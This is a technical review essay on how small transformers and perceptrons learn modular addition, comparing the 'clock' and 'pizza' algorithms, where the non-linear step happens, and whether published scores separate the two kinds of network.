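The phase distributions avoid this circularity. The group assumes simple neurons when it reads a pair of phases from each neuron's peak, but the distributions would look different if that assumption were badly wrong. A pure clock neuron responds equally to all 59 pairs with a given sum, and these pairs lie at every distance from the diagonal. Small irregularities would determine which pair counted as the peak, so the recorded peaks would be widely scattered. Under trainable attention they were concentrated near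 the diagonal, which is evidence against pure clock neurons even without the theorem.

Mixed neurons, which receive a simple input plus a weaker wave in a + b, are harder to rule out because they can still peak on the diagonal and have ordinary-looking phases. The paper reports some neurons of this kind in the first layer of trainable-attention networks. In the published clock model, such waves can account for less than 1% of the variance in the one cluster examined, but the paper gives no comparable figure for its own trained networks.

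The claim that the clock does not arise naturally should also be read more narrowly than it is worded. In *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report clock-like waves in a + b in the later layers and the logits of both kinds of transformer. Their evidence rules out only a network whose attention finishes adding the angles before the first layer of neurons.

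## Where the non-linear step takes place

A network can't add two angles from their coordinates using weighted sums alone. It also needs a non-linear step, which can take place in the attention layer, the ReLU layer, or both, and published descriptions of the clock disagree about which. Zhong and colleagues assign the multiplication to attention. Nanda and colleagues, who discovered the algorithm, wrote that the attention and ReLU layers compute the product together. Yip and colleagues describe the ReLU layer as multiplying its inputs. If trainable attention does the multiplying, clock and pizza networks differ at their central step, but if the ReLU layer does most of it in both, they differ only in what attention adds.

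### How attention can multiply

The transformer that Nanda's group took apart reads three symbols (a, b and an equals sign) and gives its answer at the equals sign. There, each head divides a total weight of 1 among the three positions by a rule called softmax, which raises e to the power of each position's score and divides by the sum of the results. The equals sign gave itself only 0.1% to 0.4% of the weight, and removing that share did not affect performance. In effect, two positions remain. If a's position has score x and b's has score y, the weight on a is

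A = eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ) = 1 / (1 + e^(y − x)).

This is the sigmoid function of x − y, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ when the scores are equal. The weight on b is 1 − A.

Let v(a) be the vector that the head copies from a's position. The head's output is then

A·v(a) + (1 − A)·v(b) = ½[v(a) + v(b)] + (A − ½)·[v(a) − v(b)].

The first term is the pizza's average. The second multiplies two quantities that depend on a and b, which is the kind of product the clock needs.

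Suppose that v(a) is a's point on a circle and that the weight follows a wave of the same frequency, so that A = ½ + γ[cos(wa + θ) − cos(wb + θ)]. The sum-to-product identities then turn the second term into

2γ·sin²(w(a−b)/2) × (a fixed vector − the point at angle w(a+b) + θ).

So attention can produce a point at the full angle of the sum. But the factor sin²(w(a−b)/2) is zero when a = b, because the two positions then hold the same vector, and any weighted average of two identical vectors is that vector. Unless the embedding also contains a circle of twice the frequency, heads of this kind cannot complete the clock computation by themselves, and the ReLU layer has to do at least part of it.

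The factor is largest for pairs on opposite sides of the circle, where the average is weakest. For 40 and 11 at frequency 3 with n = 59, the midpoint is 0.08 from the center, but with γ = 0.3 the point at the sum's angle has a strength of about 0.6. Trainable attention could therefore help the pizza algorithm with these pairs, as the doubled frequencies do in the uniform-attention networks that Yip's group studied.

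### What the heads did in one network

Nanda and colleagues found attention weights of this form in their network for addition modulo 113. The equals sign never changes, so the score for each number comes from a fixed table. A single wave explained between 92% and 99% of the variance in each head's table, and a wave in *a* minus the same wave in *b* explained 97.9% to 99.1% of the variance in the attention weights.

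The sigmoid acted almost linearly on this pattern. Although its inputs ranged from about −5 to 5, a straight line explained 97.5% of the variance in its output. Replacing the sigmoid with the best-fitting line even lowered the test loss, the network's error on unseen pairs, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.12 × 10⁻⁷. The multiplication therefore comes from weighting one position against the other, and the sigmoid's curve contributes little.

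Only two of the four heads supplied products, however. In head 0, the attention weights and the copied vectors both had frequency 35, and in head 2 both had frequency 52. Heads 1 and 3 both had weights of frequency 42, but with opposite signs, and they copied all five of the network's frequencies in almost the same way. Their weights on a therefore added up to about 1, so the products canceled and left v(a) + v(b). Nanda's group suggests that these heads amplify the embeddings, which weight decay keeps small. If one of the two had copied its vectors with the opposite sign, the averages would have canceled and left a pure product.

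So no head supplies a useful product at frequencies 14, 41 and 42. The table shows how well waves in a + b still describe the neurons' outputs along the two directions the network reads for each frequency.

| Frequency | Head supplying a product | Variance explained by cos(w(a+b)) | Variance explained by sin(w(a+b)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | Head 0 | 96.8% | 96.5% |
| 52 | Head 2 | 97.4% | 98.2% |
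| 14 | None | 93.2% | 93.5% |
| 41 | None | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 42 | None | 96.4% | 96.4% |

The fits at frequencies 41 and 42 are about as good as the fit at 35, but at 41 and 42 the neurons receive little more than the sum of the two embeddings, as in a uniform-attention network. The ReLU layer must therefore create the wave in a + b at those two frequencies. This is strong evidence that attention alone does not perform the non-linear step, because it comes from the network in which researchers first found the clock.

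Even the multiplying heads mostly compute an average. Head 0's fitted coefficients give a γ of about 0.3. If the vectors it copies trace a true circle, the product term accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the head's output.

The group also deleted the heads' output, which raised the loss to 24.3. A network that assigned equal probability to all 113 answers would have a loss of 4.7. But this test doesn't show whether the heads multiply, because a and b can reach the equals sign only through them. Deleting the connection that bypasses attention raised the loss almost as much, to 19.1, even though that connection carries only a constant vector at the equals sign.

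### Before and after the ReLU

The rest of the evidence for multiplication comes from the neurons. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's output with a second-degree polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency, which allows products such as cos(wa)·cos(wb). For 433 of the 512 neurons, this explained more than 85% of the variance. Replacing those neurons' outputs with the polynomials raised the loss by only 3%. When they kept only the waves in a + b, the loss fell by 77%.

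These experiments show that the network reads its answer from waves in a + b, but not where those waves arise, because the group measured the neurons after the ReLU. The input to a simple neuron with two equally strong waves and no constant term contains no products. Yet a Fourier expansion of the neuron's output shows that a second-degree polynomial explains 98.6% of the variance, and that about 11% of the variance is a wave in a + b.

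The ReLU creates this wave because it is non-linear. The absolute-value part of its output rises on both sides of zero, roughly as a square does. The square of a sum contains the product xy, since (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y².

This also removes an apparent conflict in the literature. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues contrast the simple first-layer neurons that McCracken and colleagues found with the second-degree neurons in Nanda's account. McCracken's fits describe the ReLU's input and Nanda's describe its output, so both can be right about the same neuron.

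### A weak non-linearity

Some first-layer neurons do receive products from attention. In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that a few neurons in trainable-attention networks receive a wave in a + b as well as the usual waves in a and b, all at the same frequency. (The paper's formula for the extra wave includes the candidate answer c. A first-layer neuron has no access to c, so the c in the formula presumably stands for a phase.) These second-order neurons leave faint patches of activity away from the line a = b in the summed output of a whole cluster. The patches appear only under trainable attention, and their position fits the factor sin²(w(a−b)/2), which is zero on that line.

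The group concludes that the network uses attention "like a weak non-linear layer." It considers attention too weak to give every neuron in a cluster the second-order waves typical of the second and third layers. The algebra supports this view, because the number A − ½ that multiplies v(a) − v(b) cannot exceed ½ in size, and each head also passes on the plain average unless another head cancels it.

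The appendix does not give the number of second-order neurons. In the published clock model's cluster, second-order waves made up less than 1% of the variance. Products made up a much larger share of head 0's output in Nanda's network, although heads 1 and 3 then diluted that share with plain sums. The networks also differ in modulus, input format and weight decay, so how weak attention is may depend on the training settings.

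Deeper layers do not need attention to multiply, because the first ReLU layer already creates waves in a + b and later layers can pass them on by weighted sums. The second-order waves in the later layers of both kinds of transformer are therefore weak evidence about the role of attention. Persistent homology revealed a small difference, with fewer discs in the later layers under trainable attention. This would fit attention doing a little of the multiplication before the first ReLU layer.

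### The ReLU layer as numerical integration

If the ReLU layer performs most of the non-linear step, we still need to know how. Zhong and colleagues fed points at angle t into the 44 neurons that served the largest circle in one of their MLPs, and the neurons' weighted sum was close to 8·cos(2t + 2). This result does not explain why those 44 sets of weights double the angle.

Yip and colleagues offer an explanation. They studied transformers whose attention weights are fixed at ½. Write s for w(a+b)/2, half the angle of the sum. A neuron with phase φ then receives

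cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(s + φ),

and its weight on the logit for c is close to a multiple of cos(wc + 2φ). The phase on the way out is twice the phase on the way in. In the cluster at frequency 12 of their main network, this rule fitted the phases with an R² above 0.99. McCracken's simple neuron has the same property, because its output phase is the sum of its two input phases.

Set the factor cos(w(a−b)/2) aside for a moment, since it is the same for every neuron in the cluster. The logit for c is a sum, over the neurons, of terms ReLU[cos(s + φ)]·cos(wc + 2φ). If the cluster had infinitely many neurons with phases spread evenly around the circle, the sum would become an integral with an exact value:

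∫ ReLU[cos(s + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(w(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π.

To see why, let u = s + φ. The second cosine becomes cos(wc − 2s + 2u), which splits into cos(wc − 2s)·cos 2u − sin(wc − 2s)·sin 2u. The sine part integrates to zero because ReLU(cos u) is the same for u and −u, while sin 2u changes sign. This leaves cos(wc − 2s) times the integral of cos u·cos 2u over the half-turn where cos u is positive, and that integral is ⅔. Since 2s = w(a+b), the result is the wave that peaks at the right answer.

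The factor set aside can be negative, which flips the sign of every input. This is equivalent to shifting every φ by half a turn. The output weights depend on 2φ, which shifts by a full turn, so neither the weights nor the integral changes. The layer therefore treats opposite pizza slices alike. Multiplying the integral by the factor's absolute value gives the pizza logit.

A real cluster has finitely many neurons, so it can only approximate the integral, which it does with a sum of rectangles. Each neuron samples the curve at its own phase. The curve's value there is the height of a rectangle, and the sizes of the neuron's input and output weights set the width. Five neurons with evenly spaced phases would come within a tenth of the exact peak, and the cluster at frequency 12 has over a hundred.

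### How well the integral fits

Yip and colleagues tested the account in two ways. They compared the rectangles with the exact integral for every input, and they calculated an upper bound on the error from the weights alone. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so within a rectangle the curve can differ from its sampled height by at most twice the distance from the sampled phase. To get the bound, they added these limits over all rectangles and included an allowance for phases that are not exactly doubled. The table gives the measured error and the bound as fractions of the integral's average size.

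| | Frequency 12 | Frequency 18 | Frequency 21 | Frequency 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Guaranteed bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The small measured errors are better evidence than the bound that the formula is accurate. The bound is useful because it saves computation, which the group treats as a measure of how much the explanation captures. Running the layer on all 3,481 pairs shows what it does but requires no understanding of it. Computing the bound takes a number of steps proportional to the number of weights, without going through the pairs, and a value below 1 beats the trivial guess that the integral is zero.

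The bounds in the table cover only the absolute-value part of the ReLU. The other part, half the input, integrates to zero, so there is no nonzero value to compare its error with. For the whole ReLU, the same method did better than the trivial guess at three of the four frequencies, but not at frequency 12. The group attributes the gap between bound and measurement to not fully understanding how errors in neighboring rectangles cancel.

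The account holds often but not always across 151 seeds. In 100 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights, and another 27 networks had fewer than ten exceptions among 512 neurons. Of those 100 networks, 78 followed the phase-doubling rule closely at every frequency. All the measured errors were below 0.1 in 82% of the 100 networks' 358 clusters.

The evidence that the phases are evenly spaced is weaker. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighboring phases averaged 0.054 radians with a standard deviation of 0.049, and in the larger sample the average gap exceeded the standard deviation in 54 of 100 networks. Randomly scattered phases would give similar figures. This weakens the account only slightly, because a hundred random samples can still estimate a smooth integral fairly well, and training can adjust the widths.

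### Does the account cover trainable attention?

Yip's group tested only networks with uniform attention, but the mathematics holds whether or not attention is constant, as long as the neurons have nearly simple inputs, nearly equal phases for a and b, and output phases equal to the sum of those two phases. Moisescu-Pareja's group found the first two properties in networks with trainable attention.

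Second-order neurons can also fit this account. In an appendix, Yip and colleagues derive the result for any neuron response that stays the same when a and b are swapped and when both angles, measured from the neuron's phase, change sign. Integrating such a response over all phases again gives cos(w(a + b − c)), multiplied by a factor that depends only on a − b. A simple neuron with an added wave in a + b qualifies if the added wave has twice the neuron's phase. A single attention head cannot meet this condition exactly for a whole cluster, because the head's phase θ is fixed while the neurons' phases cover the full circle. The mismatch should be small when the added wave is small.

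The idea also extends to neurons with different phases for a and b. If the two phases vary independently, the cluster approximates a double integral, and the factor that depends on a − b becomes a constant. The logits then match those of a clock, although the inputs to the ReLU contain no products. This would explain why networks that concatenate their embeddings can look like clocks without any attention. Clock-like logits in a network with trainable attention are therefore not evidence that its attention multiplied anything.

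So the integration account should approximately cover networks with trainable attention, but this is still a prediction. Testing it would require measuring the relation between input and output phases and the error of the rectangle approximation, as Yip's group did.

### A check from a different task

*Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) offers independent evidence about what reaches the ReLU when attention is trainable. The study trained a transformer on sequences that give values to letters and end with a sum to compute modulo 59, such as c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19. In this example, the network has to find the value of b before it can add. It has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a single layer of 512 neurons, and it reached over 98% accuracy on every type of sum.

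The researchers compared the vector entering the neurons with the plain sum v(a) + v(b), where a and b are the two numbers being added and v is now the vector that the second head copies. The two pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 1, far higher than for randomly shuffled numbers. The researchers then removed the attention weights and fed v(a) + v(b) directly into the neurons. This reduced network got all but two of the 3,481 pairs right (99.94%).

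They also trained linear probes, classifiers that compute only weighted sums of their inputs, to predict the network's answer from its internal vectors. The probes failed before the ReLU layer and succeeded after it. If attention had already placed the sum on a circle, a probe should have succeeded before the ReLU layer, because the clock's last step is linear.

Exoo and colleagues also report that the neurons' inputs almost perfectly match the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, though they illustrate this with a single neuron. Because the same map v handles both numbers and the two enter with nearly equal weight, the neuron's two phases must also be nearly equal. The pizza circuit uses this kind of input, and the model produced it even though its attention was not constrained to do so.

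However, the task makes this outcome more likely, because the second head has to fetch two numbers from positions that change with every sequence, which leaves it less room to vary its weights to multiply. The analysis also concentrates on one training run. The study shows that a network with trainable attention can leave the whole non-linear step to the ReLU layer, but not that networks trained on addition alone usually do.

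### The measurement that would decide

In both kinds of network, the ReLU layer creates a wave in a + b. It does this without a useful product from attention at three frequencies in Nanda's network, and at every frequency that uniform-attention networks use. The networks differ in how much of that wave attention has already supplied. The amount is zero by design under uniform attention, small in the published clock model, and apparently larger at two frequencies in Nanda's network.

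Deleting either the average or the product from each head's output would test where the essential multiplication happens. After training, fixing every attention weight at ½ would delete only the product, (A − ½)·[v(a) − v(b)]. A second test could keep the product and delete the average. If attention does the multiplication, the first change should ruin the network and the second should do little harm. If the ReLU layer does it, the results should be reversed. If attention mainly strengthens the signal for pairs whose average is small, fixing the weights should reduce the correct answer's lead over the others mostly when a and b are nearly opposite on a circle.

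Two existing experiments come close to the full test. Exoo's group in effect ran the first half, but on a different task. McCracken's group replaced neurons' inputs with simple waves, but used much weaker weight decay than Nanda's or Zhong's group and measured only accuracy, which may not reveal a smaller lead for the right answer. The full test would therefore be most informative on the two original networks, Nanda's and the published clock model, and next on networks trained with the same settings from many different seeds. It should record the lead for every pair and examine each frequency separately.

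## Whether measurements separate the two kinds of network

Zhong's group devised two scores to tell clocks from pizzas. Gradient symmetricity measures how similar a logit's sensitivities to the two embeddings are, and distance irrelevance measures how little the right answer's logit depends on a − b. In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues computed both scores for new networks of all four architectures. They report that neither score always distinguishes trainable from uniform attention, though their figures show that gradient symmetricity often does.

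### The scores measured again

For gradient symmetricity, Zhong and colleagues averaged over 100 random triples of a, b and a candidate answer c. The new calculation covers all 59³ = 205,379 triples (the paper misprints the total as 205,370). This removes a sampling error that matters mostly for clock-like networks. In an exact clock with one circle, the cosine between the two gradients has a standard deviation of 0.71, so an average over 100 triples is typically off by about 0.07. That error cannot explain the gap between Model A's 99% and Model B's 33%, but it could change the order of the networks in between. The 2023 definition of distance irrelevance already used every pair of a and b.

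The perceptrons were at nearly opposite extremes. MLP-Add had high gradient symmetricity and low distance irrelevance, like a pizza circuit, and MLP-Concat had the reverse. Trainable-attention networks ranged widely between the two, and uniform-attention networks overlapped with them substantially.

The table gives the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how much two samples differ. The group also used it for phases. Each network contributes two numbers per score, the score's average and standard deviation.

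| Architectures compared | MMD, gradient symmetricity | MMD, distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform and trainable attention | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| MLP-Add and trainable attention | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| MLP-Add and uniform attention | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Trainable attention and MLP-Concat | 1.236 | 1.099 |
| Uniform attention and MLP-Concat | 1.350 | 1.226 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 1.347 | 1.249 |

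With the averages alone, the two transformers differ by 0.773 and 0.211, so the standard deviations add almost nothing.

### Significance and size

Every difference in the table is statistically significant, with p-values of at most one in a million. These tests are more reliable than the ones on pooled neurons because each observation is a separate training run. But we can infer little from them about how large the differences are. If the group used 703 networks of each kind, as it did for the phases, a shift of about a quarter of a standard deviation would produce such a p-value.

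The MMDs are more informative, but they are hard to interpret without a scale. With the Gaussian kernel that the group used for phases, an MMD cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41. If the scores of both transformers followed bell curves of equal width, an MMD of 0.77 would put the two averages about two standard deviations apart, and the best single cut-off would assign about 85% of networks to the right architecture. An MMD of 0.21 would put the averages half a standard deviation apart, and the best cut-off would be right about 60% of the time, barely better than guessing. The real distributions have unequal widths, so these percentages are rough, but they show that distance irrelevance hardly separates the transformers, while gradient symmetricity separates them well, with exceptions.

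The appendix nevertheless concludes that the two transformers are "very close to each other under all metrics." This seems inconsistent with its tables, which label the gap in gradient symmetricity "very strong" in one place and "extremely strong" in another. The two transformers are, however, closer to each other on both scores than any other pair of architectures is.

According to the same appendix, both transformers are far from vector addition, the operation that MLP-Add performs. But the main text describes MLP-Add and the two transformers as nearly the same. An earlier workshop paper by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, *The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, went further and called clock and pizza circuits "equivalent representations."

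Part of the conflict comes from how MMD works. MLP-Add's logits depend only on the sum of the two embeddings, so its two gradients are always identical and every MLP-Add network scores exactly 1. Uniform attention can fall slightly short of 1, because b's embedding also reaches the answer position through a connection that bypasses attention. When both groups are tightly bunched, even a small gap between them can push the MMD towards its maximum. A widely scattered group gets a lower MMD, even if most of its members are further away. This probably explains why trainable attention is closer to MLP-Add than uniform attention is by the MMDs in the table, although the paper's text puts them in the opposite order. The MMD of 1.273 therefore shows that uniform attention and MLP-Add are easy to tell apart, but it doesn't show that they work very differently.

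The opposite problem affects the phase comparison, where the MMD between the two transformers was only 0.034. The group used the median distance between points to set the distance at which two points stop counting as similar. If neurons are spread evenly along the diagonal of a 59 × 59 grid, that median is about 24 steps. At that scale, a gap of one or two steps between a neuron's phases has little effect on the MMD.

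The phases also describe only the input to the first ReLU layer, whereas the 2023 scores depend on everything from the embeddings to the logits. The claim of near-identity is well supported for that input, but the 2023 scores do not show that it holds for the whole network.

### What the scores respond to

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that both scores only detect whether a neuron's phases for a and b differ. The mathematics partly supports this. A neuron's phase for a is the direction in which moving a's point on the circle raises the neuron's input fastest, and its phase for b is defined the same way. If the two phases agree, the neuron passes the same gradient back to both embeddings.

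For distance irrelevance, the integral that Yip's group used can be extended to unequal phases. Let φ and ψ be a neuron's phases for a and b, as angles. If a cluster's phases are evenly spread and its output phases equal φ + ψ, the neurons with a given gap φ − ψ contribute

|cos((w(a − b) − (φ − ψ))/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

With no gap, this is the pizza logit. When the gaps vary, the cluster averages the first factor over them, which smooths out its dips. If half the neurons have a gap of 60 degrees and the rest a gap of −60 degrees, the averaged factor ranges from 0.43 to 0.87 instead of from 0 to 1. If the gaps cover the whole circle evenly, the factor is constant and the logits are the same as a clock's. The size of the main wave in a − b is proportional to ρ, the average of cos(φ − ψ), so a network can lie anywhere between the two patterns.

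The far end of this range occurs in practice. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports two-layer networks whose phases are evenly spread and independent of one another, with output phases equal to the sum of the input phases. Sager and colleagues measured a distance irrelevance of at least 0.97 in all their networks, which receive the two inputs side by side and have no attention. All of them would count as clocks under the 2023 cut-off of 0.6.

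A distance irrelevance near 1 means that the right answer's logit does not noticeably depend on a − b, whatever else it depends on. A high score therefore does not require clock logits. In Sager's networks, clock formulas explained only 42% to 68% of the variance in the logits for most learning rules. With a modulus of 31, even independent random noise in the right answer's logit would give a score of about 0.976.

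However, phases alone do not explain the published clock model, Model B. In the one cluster that Moisescu-Pareja's group examined, ρ was above 0.98, so by the formula above the model's logits should depend on a − b almost as strongly as a pizza's. Yet Model B has a distance irrelevance of 0.85 and a gradient symmetricity of only 33%. With that distance irrelevance, a − b can account for at most 1 − 0.85², or 28%, of the variation in the right answer's logit. For Model A, the limit is 97%.

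The group says that how well the learned frequencies "intersect" also affects trainable-attention networks. If this means that the circles' weak spots fall at different values of a − b, the total varies less with a − b, and small irregularities raise the score. That could explain differences between seeds, but it probably doesn't explain Model B, whose logits showed no dependence on a − b even when Zhong's group isolated single circles.

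Attention is a more likely cause. In the 2023 design, the network gives its answer at b's position, so b's embedding helps set the attention weights in a way that a's does not. This could make the gradients unequal even when the phases agree. It can't be the whole explanation, because Zhong and colleagues got very similar results after adding an equals sign, which moves the answer to a neutral position. Products from attention could also strengthen the weak pairs, although they make up less than 1% of the variance in the cluster examined. Measuring the phases and both scores for every circle in Model B would show which explanation is right.

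### Training settings that differ between the studies

The studies also trained their networks differently, and some of these differences could move a network towards one end of the range. The table lists the settings for one-layer transformers and, for comparison, the re-run's perceptrons. The neuron count for the 2023 study is for its standard width of 128.

| Study | Networks | Learning rate | Weight decay | Neurons |
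|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | All transformers | 0.001 | 2 (direct) | 512 |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | Uniform attention | 0.00025 | 0.000001 (penalty) | 1,024 |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | Trainable attention | 0.00075 | 0.000025 (penalty) | 1,024 |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | Both perceptrons | 0.0005 | 0.0001 (penalty) | 1,024 |
| McCracken and colleagues, width experiment | Both transformers | 0.0005 | 0.0001 (penalty) | 512 to 16,384 |

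The weight decay values can't be compared directly because the studies applied weight decay differently. Zhong's group used AdamW, an optimizer that shrinks every weight directly, by 0.2% per step at their settings. That would halve an unused weight in about 350 steps. The later studies used Adam and added a penalty on large weights to the training objective. Adam rescales the penalty along with the rest of the gradient, so, as Sager and colleagues point out, the penalty has a stronger effect on weights whose gradients are small. A weak penalty can therefore shrink unused weights to near zero while barely limiting useful ones.

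This difference affects the finished network. In Sager's reference networks, trained with Adam and a penalty, the first layer worked as if about 60% of its neurons carried equal weight and the rest none. With AdamW the figure was 91%. Distance irrelevance, however, stayed above 0.97 with each of eight other optimizers in place of Adam. That result covers only networks that concatenate their inputs, which already score at the top of the scale, so it does not show that the measure would be as stable in transformers.

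Weight decay may also explain why the uniform-attention networks scored so differently from MLP-Add on distance irrelevance. MLP-Add was trained with weight decay 100 times stronger. Strong decay seems to remove the circles of doubled frequency that fill in a pizza's weak spots, so MLP-Add may have lost these circles while the uniform-attention networks kept them. The extra circles would make the logits depend less on a − b without changing how the first layer combines its inputs.

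Width could have narrowed the gap between the transformers, since in the sweeps by Zhong and colleagues, wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become clocks. The re-run kept the embeddings at 128 numbers but had twice as many neurons as the 2023 networks with embeddings of that size. If wider networks favor the pizza because they have more neurons, some trainable-attention networks in the re-run would have moved towards it. Batch size also differed. Zhong's group used the whole training set for each update, while Moisescu-Pareja's group used 59 pairs at a time.

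McCracken and colleagues' width experiment avoids the mismatch between the two transformers because it used the same learning rate and penalty for both kinds of attention. They reported how well waves fitted the neurons, but not the 2023 scores. Computing those scores for that experiment's networks would show how much of the 0.775 comes from attention itself.

### Two classes, one class or a continuum

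Together, the measurements favor a continuum, in which networks with the two kinds of attention occupy different but overlapping parts. The networks nearly form a single class at the input to the first ReLU layer. After that point, they differ in degree, and no published measurement shows a gap in scores between clocks and pizzas.

The 2023 paper also contains support for this view. Its introduction describes sharp transitions between algorithms, but its discussion of the sweeps refers to a continuous change and possible hybrids. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues call clock and pizza "not distinct" in *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, while reporting that both architectures contain both motifs.

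The evidence against two classes is not conclusive. A wide range of scores among trainable-attention networks could come from one broad group or from two narrower groups that partly overlap, and an MMD between architectures cannot distinguish these cases. The 2023 sweeps cannot distinguish them either, because each run used a newly drawn attention rate, and a network with an intermediate score might have had an intermediate rate.

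A sweep to settle the matter would train several hundred seeds at each of about ten attention rates from 0 to 1. It would hold the learning rate, type and strength of weight decay, batch size and width fixed, and keep non-circular networks in the sample. For every circle, the experimenters would record both scores, the gap between phases, and the share of the first layer's input that is already a wave in a + b. They would also record how much the right answer's lead over the next-best candidate varies with a − b, since distance irrelevance does not show the size of that variation.

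If there are two classes, the scores at intermediate attention rates should form two separate peaks, and raising the rate should move networks from one peak to the other. If the networks form a continuum, the scores should form a single peak that shifts as the rate rises. If attention makes no real difference, the peak should not move. Repeating the sweep at several widths and strengths of weight decay would show whether those settings also move the peak.

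## What should count as the same algorithm

Researchers writing in 2026 still disagree about how many algorithms these networks learn. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both kinds of transformer "implement the same algorithm." Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, credits Zhong's group with showing that addition has several algorithmic solutions, then credits McCracken's group with unifying all the known ones. Riemenschneider and Frank write that the standard network uses the clock and mention other algorithms only in a footnote. Tan and colleagues cite Nanda's and Zhong's results together as evidence for a single circular structure. Nguyen, Tan's group, and Riemenschneider and Frank mention the question only in passing, so their wording is not evidence for either view.

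Part of the disagreement is over what "the same algorithm" means. Zhong's group classifies a network by the pattern in its logits, McCracken's group by its overall strategy, and Moisescu-Pareja's group by the shape of its internal representations. These standards can lead to different classifications of the same network. For example, the uniform-attention network that Yip's group analyzed has logits closer to a clock's, but it averages its inputs as a pizza circuit does.

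### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that a system that processes information needs describing at three levels.

| Level | What it describes | In modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | The problem | Find the remainder of a + b after division by n |
| Algorithmic | The procedure | Place a and b on circles, combine the points, score the candidates |
| Implementational | The physical realization | Particular weights, phases and numbers of neurons |

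The clock and the pizza both belong at the algorithmic level, since each specifies a way of storing the numbers and a series of steps. The aCRT is harder to place. McCracken and colleagues call it a universal abstract algorithm in their main text, but a computational-level solution in an appendix that uses Marr's levels to look back on their results.

The aCRT is best seen as an algorithmic description with less detail than the clock or the pizza, because it specifies waves of a few frequencies, a cluster of neurons for each frequency, and a sum over clusters. If the computational level covers only the problem, the appendix must be wrong to call the aCRT computational, since a table of all 3,481 answers solves the same problem without waves or cosets. Marr's computational level also included the broad logic of a strategy, which makes the label somewhat defensible, but the aCRT specifies more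 than that.

If the aCRT only restated the problem, the 2025 paper's finding that clocks and pizzas share it would be unsurprising. If the aCRT is a coarse description of the procedure, the finding is a real discovery, but two networks can both fit that description and still differ in the finer steps that Zhong's group described.

Researchers also differ in how much of a network they count as one algorithm. McCracken's group uses the word for the strategy of the whole network, and notes that earlier researchers used it for the computation at a single frequency. Zhong's group therefore sees three main pizzas running in parallel in Model A, while McCracken's group sees one algorithm with several clusters.

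### A queue, a linked list or a stack

McCracken's group defends its broader usage with the comparison to breadth-first search, which works the same way on a queue or a linked list. The search always visits the oldest point on its waiting list next, however the programmer stores that list. (The example is a little loose, because a queue is a rule for taking items out and a linked list is one way to store them, so a single program can use both.)

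Replacing the queue with a stack, which returns the newest item first, looks like a similar change, but it turns the program into a depth-first search. The program still reaches every point, but in a different order, and it no longer reliably finds the shortest routes. So the size of a change in the code is a poor guide to whether the algorithm has changed. It is more useful to ask whether the intermediate results and the guarantees stay the same.

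For Zhong and colleagues, the key difference is that the clock multiplies and the pizza takes absolute values. That choice by itself does resemble a choice of storage. Suppose a pizza network could square numbers instead of taking absolute values. From the midpoint (x, y) it could compute x² − y² and 2xy, which are the coordinates of

cos²(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b))).

The network would now multiply, but its result would still depend on a − b, and the signal for nearly opposite pairs would be even weaker.

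Conversely, a network can build the clock's products without multiplying a's coordinates by b's directly, because

uv = [(u + v)² − (u − v)²]/4.

With u = cos(wa) and v = cos(wb), this formula needs both the sum and the difference of the two coordinates, but a pizza passes on only the sum. When n is odd, the midpoint (x, y) still contains enough information to recover the clock's result, since (x² − y²)/(x² + y²) = cos(w(a+b)). But this requires an extra division by the midpoint's squared distance from the center, which is close to zero for nearly opposite pairs, so the division would magnify any error in the midpoint. The two algorithms differ more fundamentally in whether the signal weakens for such pairs than in whether they use products or absolute values.

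The intermediate results also differ. In a clock, all pairs with the same sum land on one point on the circle, whereas in a pizza they are spread along a line through the center. The two formulas also guarantee different leads for the right answer. With Model A's three main frequencies, the clock formula puts the right answer 1.06 ahead of the best wrong answer for every pair, while the pizza formula's lead is only 0.20 for the pair 40 and 11. McCracken's theorem on frequencies requires a lead of δm, which is 0.3 with three frequencies and δ = 0.1, so only the clock formula meets the requirement.

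Breadth-first search keeps its guarantee however the programmer stores the queue, but the aCRT's guarantee holds only if something, such as the circles of doubled frequency, compensates for the pizza's weak spots. The analogy therefore fits networks with such repairs better than it fits a pure pizza.

### How much the shared scheme rules out

We may learn little about either circuit from a scheme broad enough to cover both. McCracken's group concedes part of this when proving that a simple neuron is active on an approximate coset containing the answer (Theorem 4.4). They write that all sinusoidal functions satisfy the theorem, and credit the short proof to a "very powerful definition" of approximate cosets. So once we know that a neuron's input is sinusoidal, the theorem adds no restriction.

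The theorem's claim about later layers is even weaker. It holds because each neuron takes a weighted sum of earlier outputs, and a weighted sum of approximate cosets can reproduce any pattern if it has enough terms.

The group also interprets its evidence flexibly, and its definition accommodates unexpected results so easily that it is hard to test. They counted the preference for exact cosets at modulus 66 as strong support for the scheme, but did not count the lack of any preference at modulus 91 against it. They also found a few neurons with half the usual frequency, which earlier theories had excluded, and noted that their definition covers these too.

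McCracken and colleagues reply that they never meant the theorem to prove their claim alone. Its proof assumes that neurons learn waves, and most of their paper shows that they do. This is a good reply, because the neurons could easily have learned something else. With n = 59, a simple neuron's wave is positive on about 29 numbers. Only 1,711 of the roughly 6 × 10¹⁶ sets of 29 numbers form an approximate coset, so a neuron that responded to an arbitrary half of the inputs would almost certainly not meet the definition.

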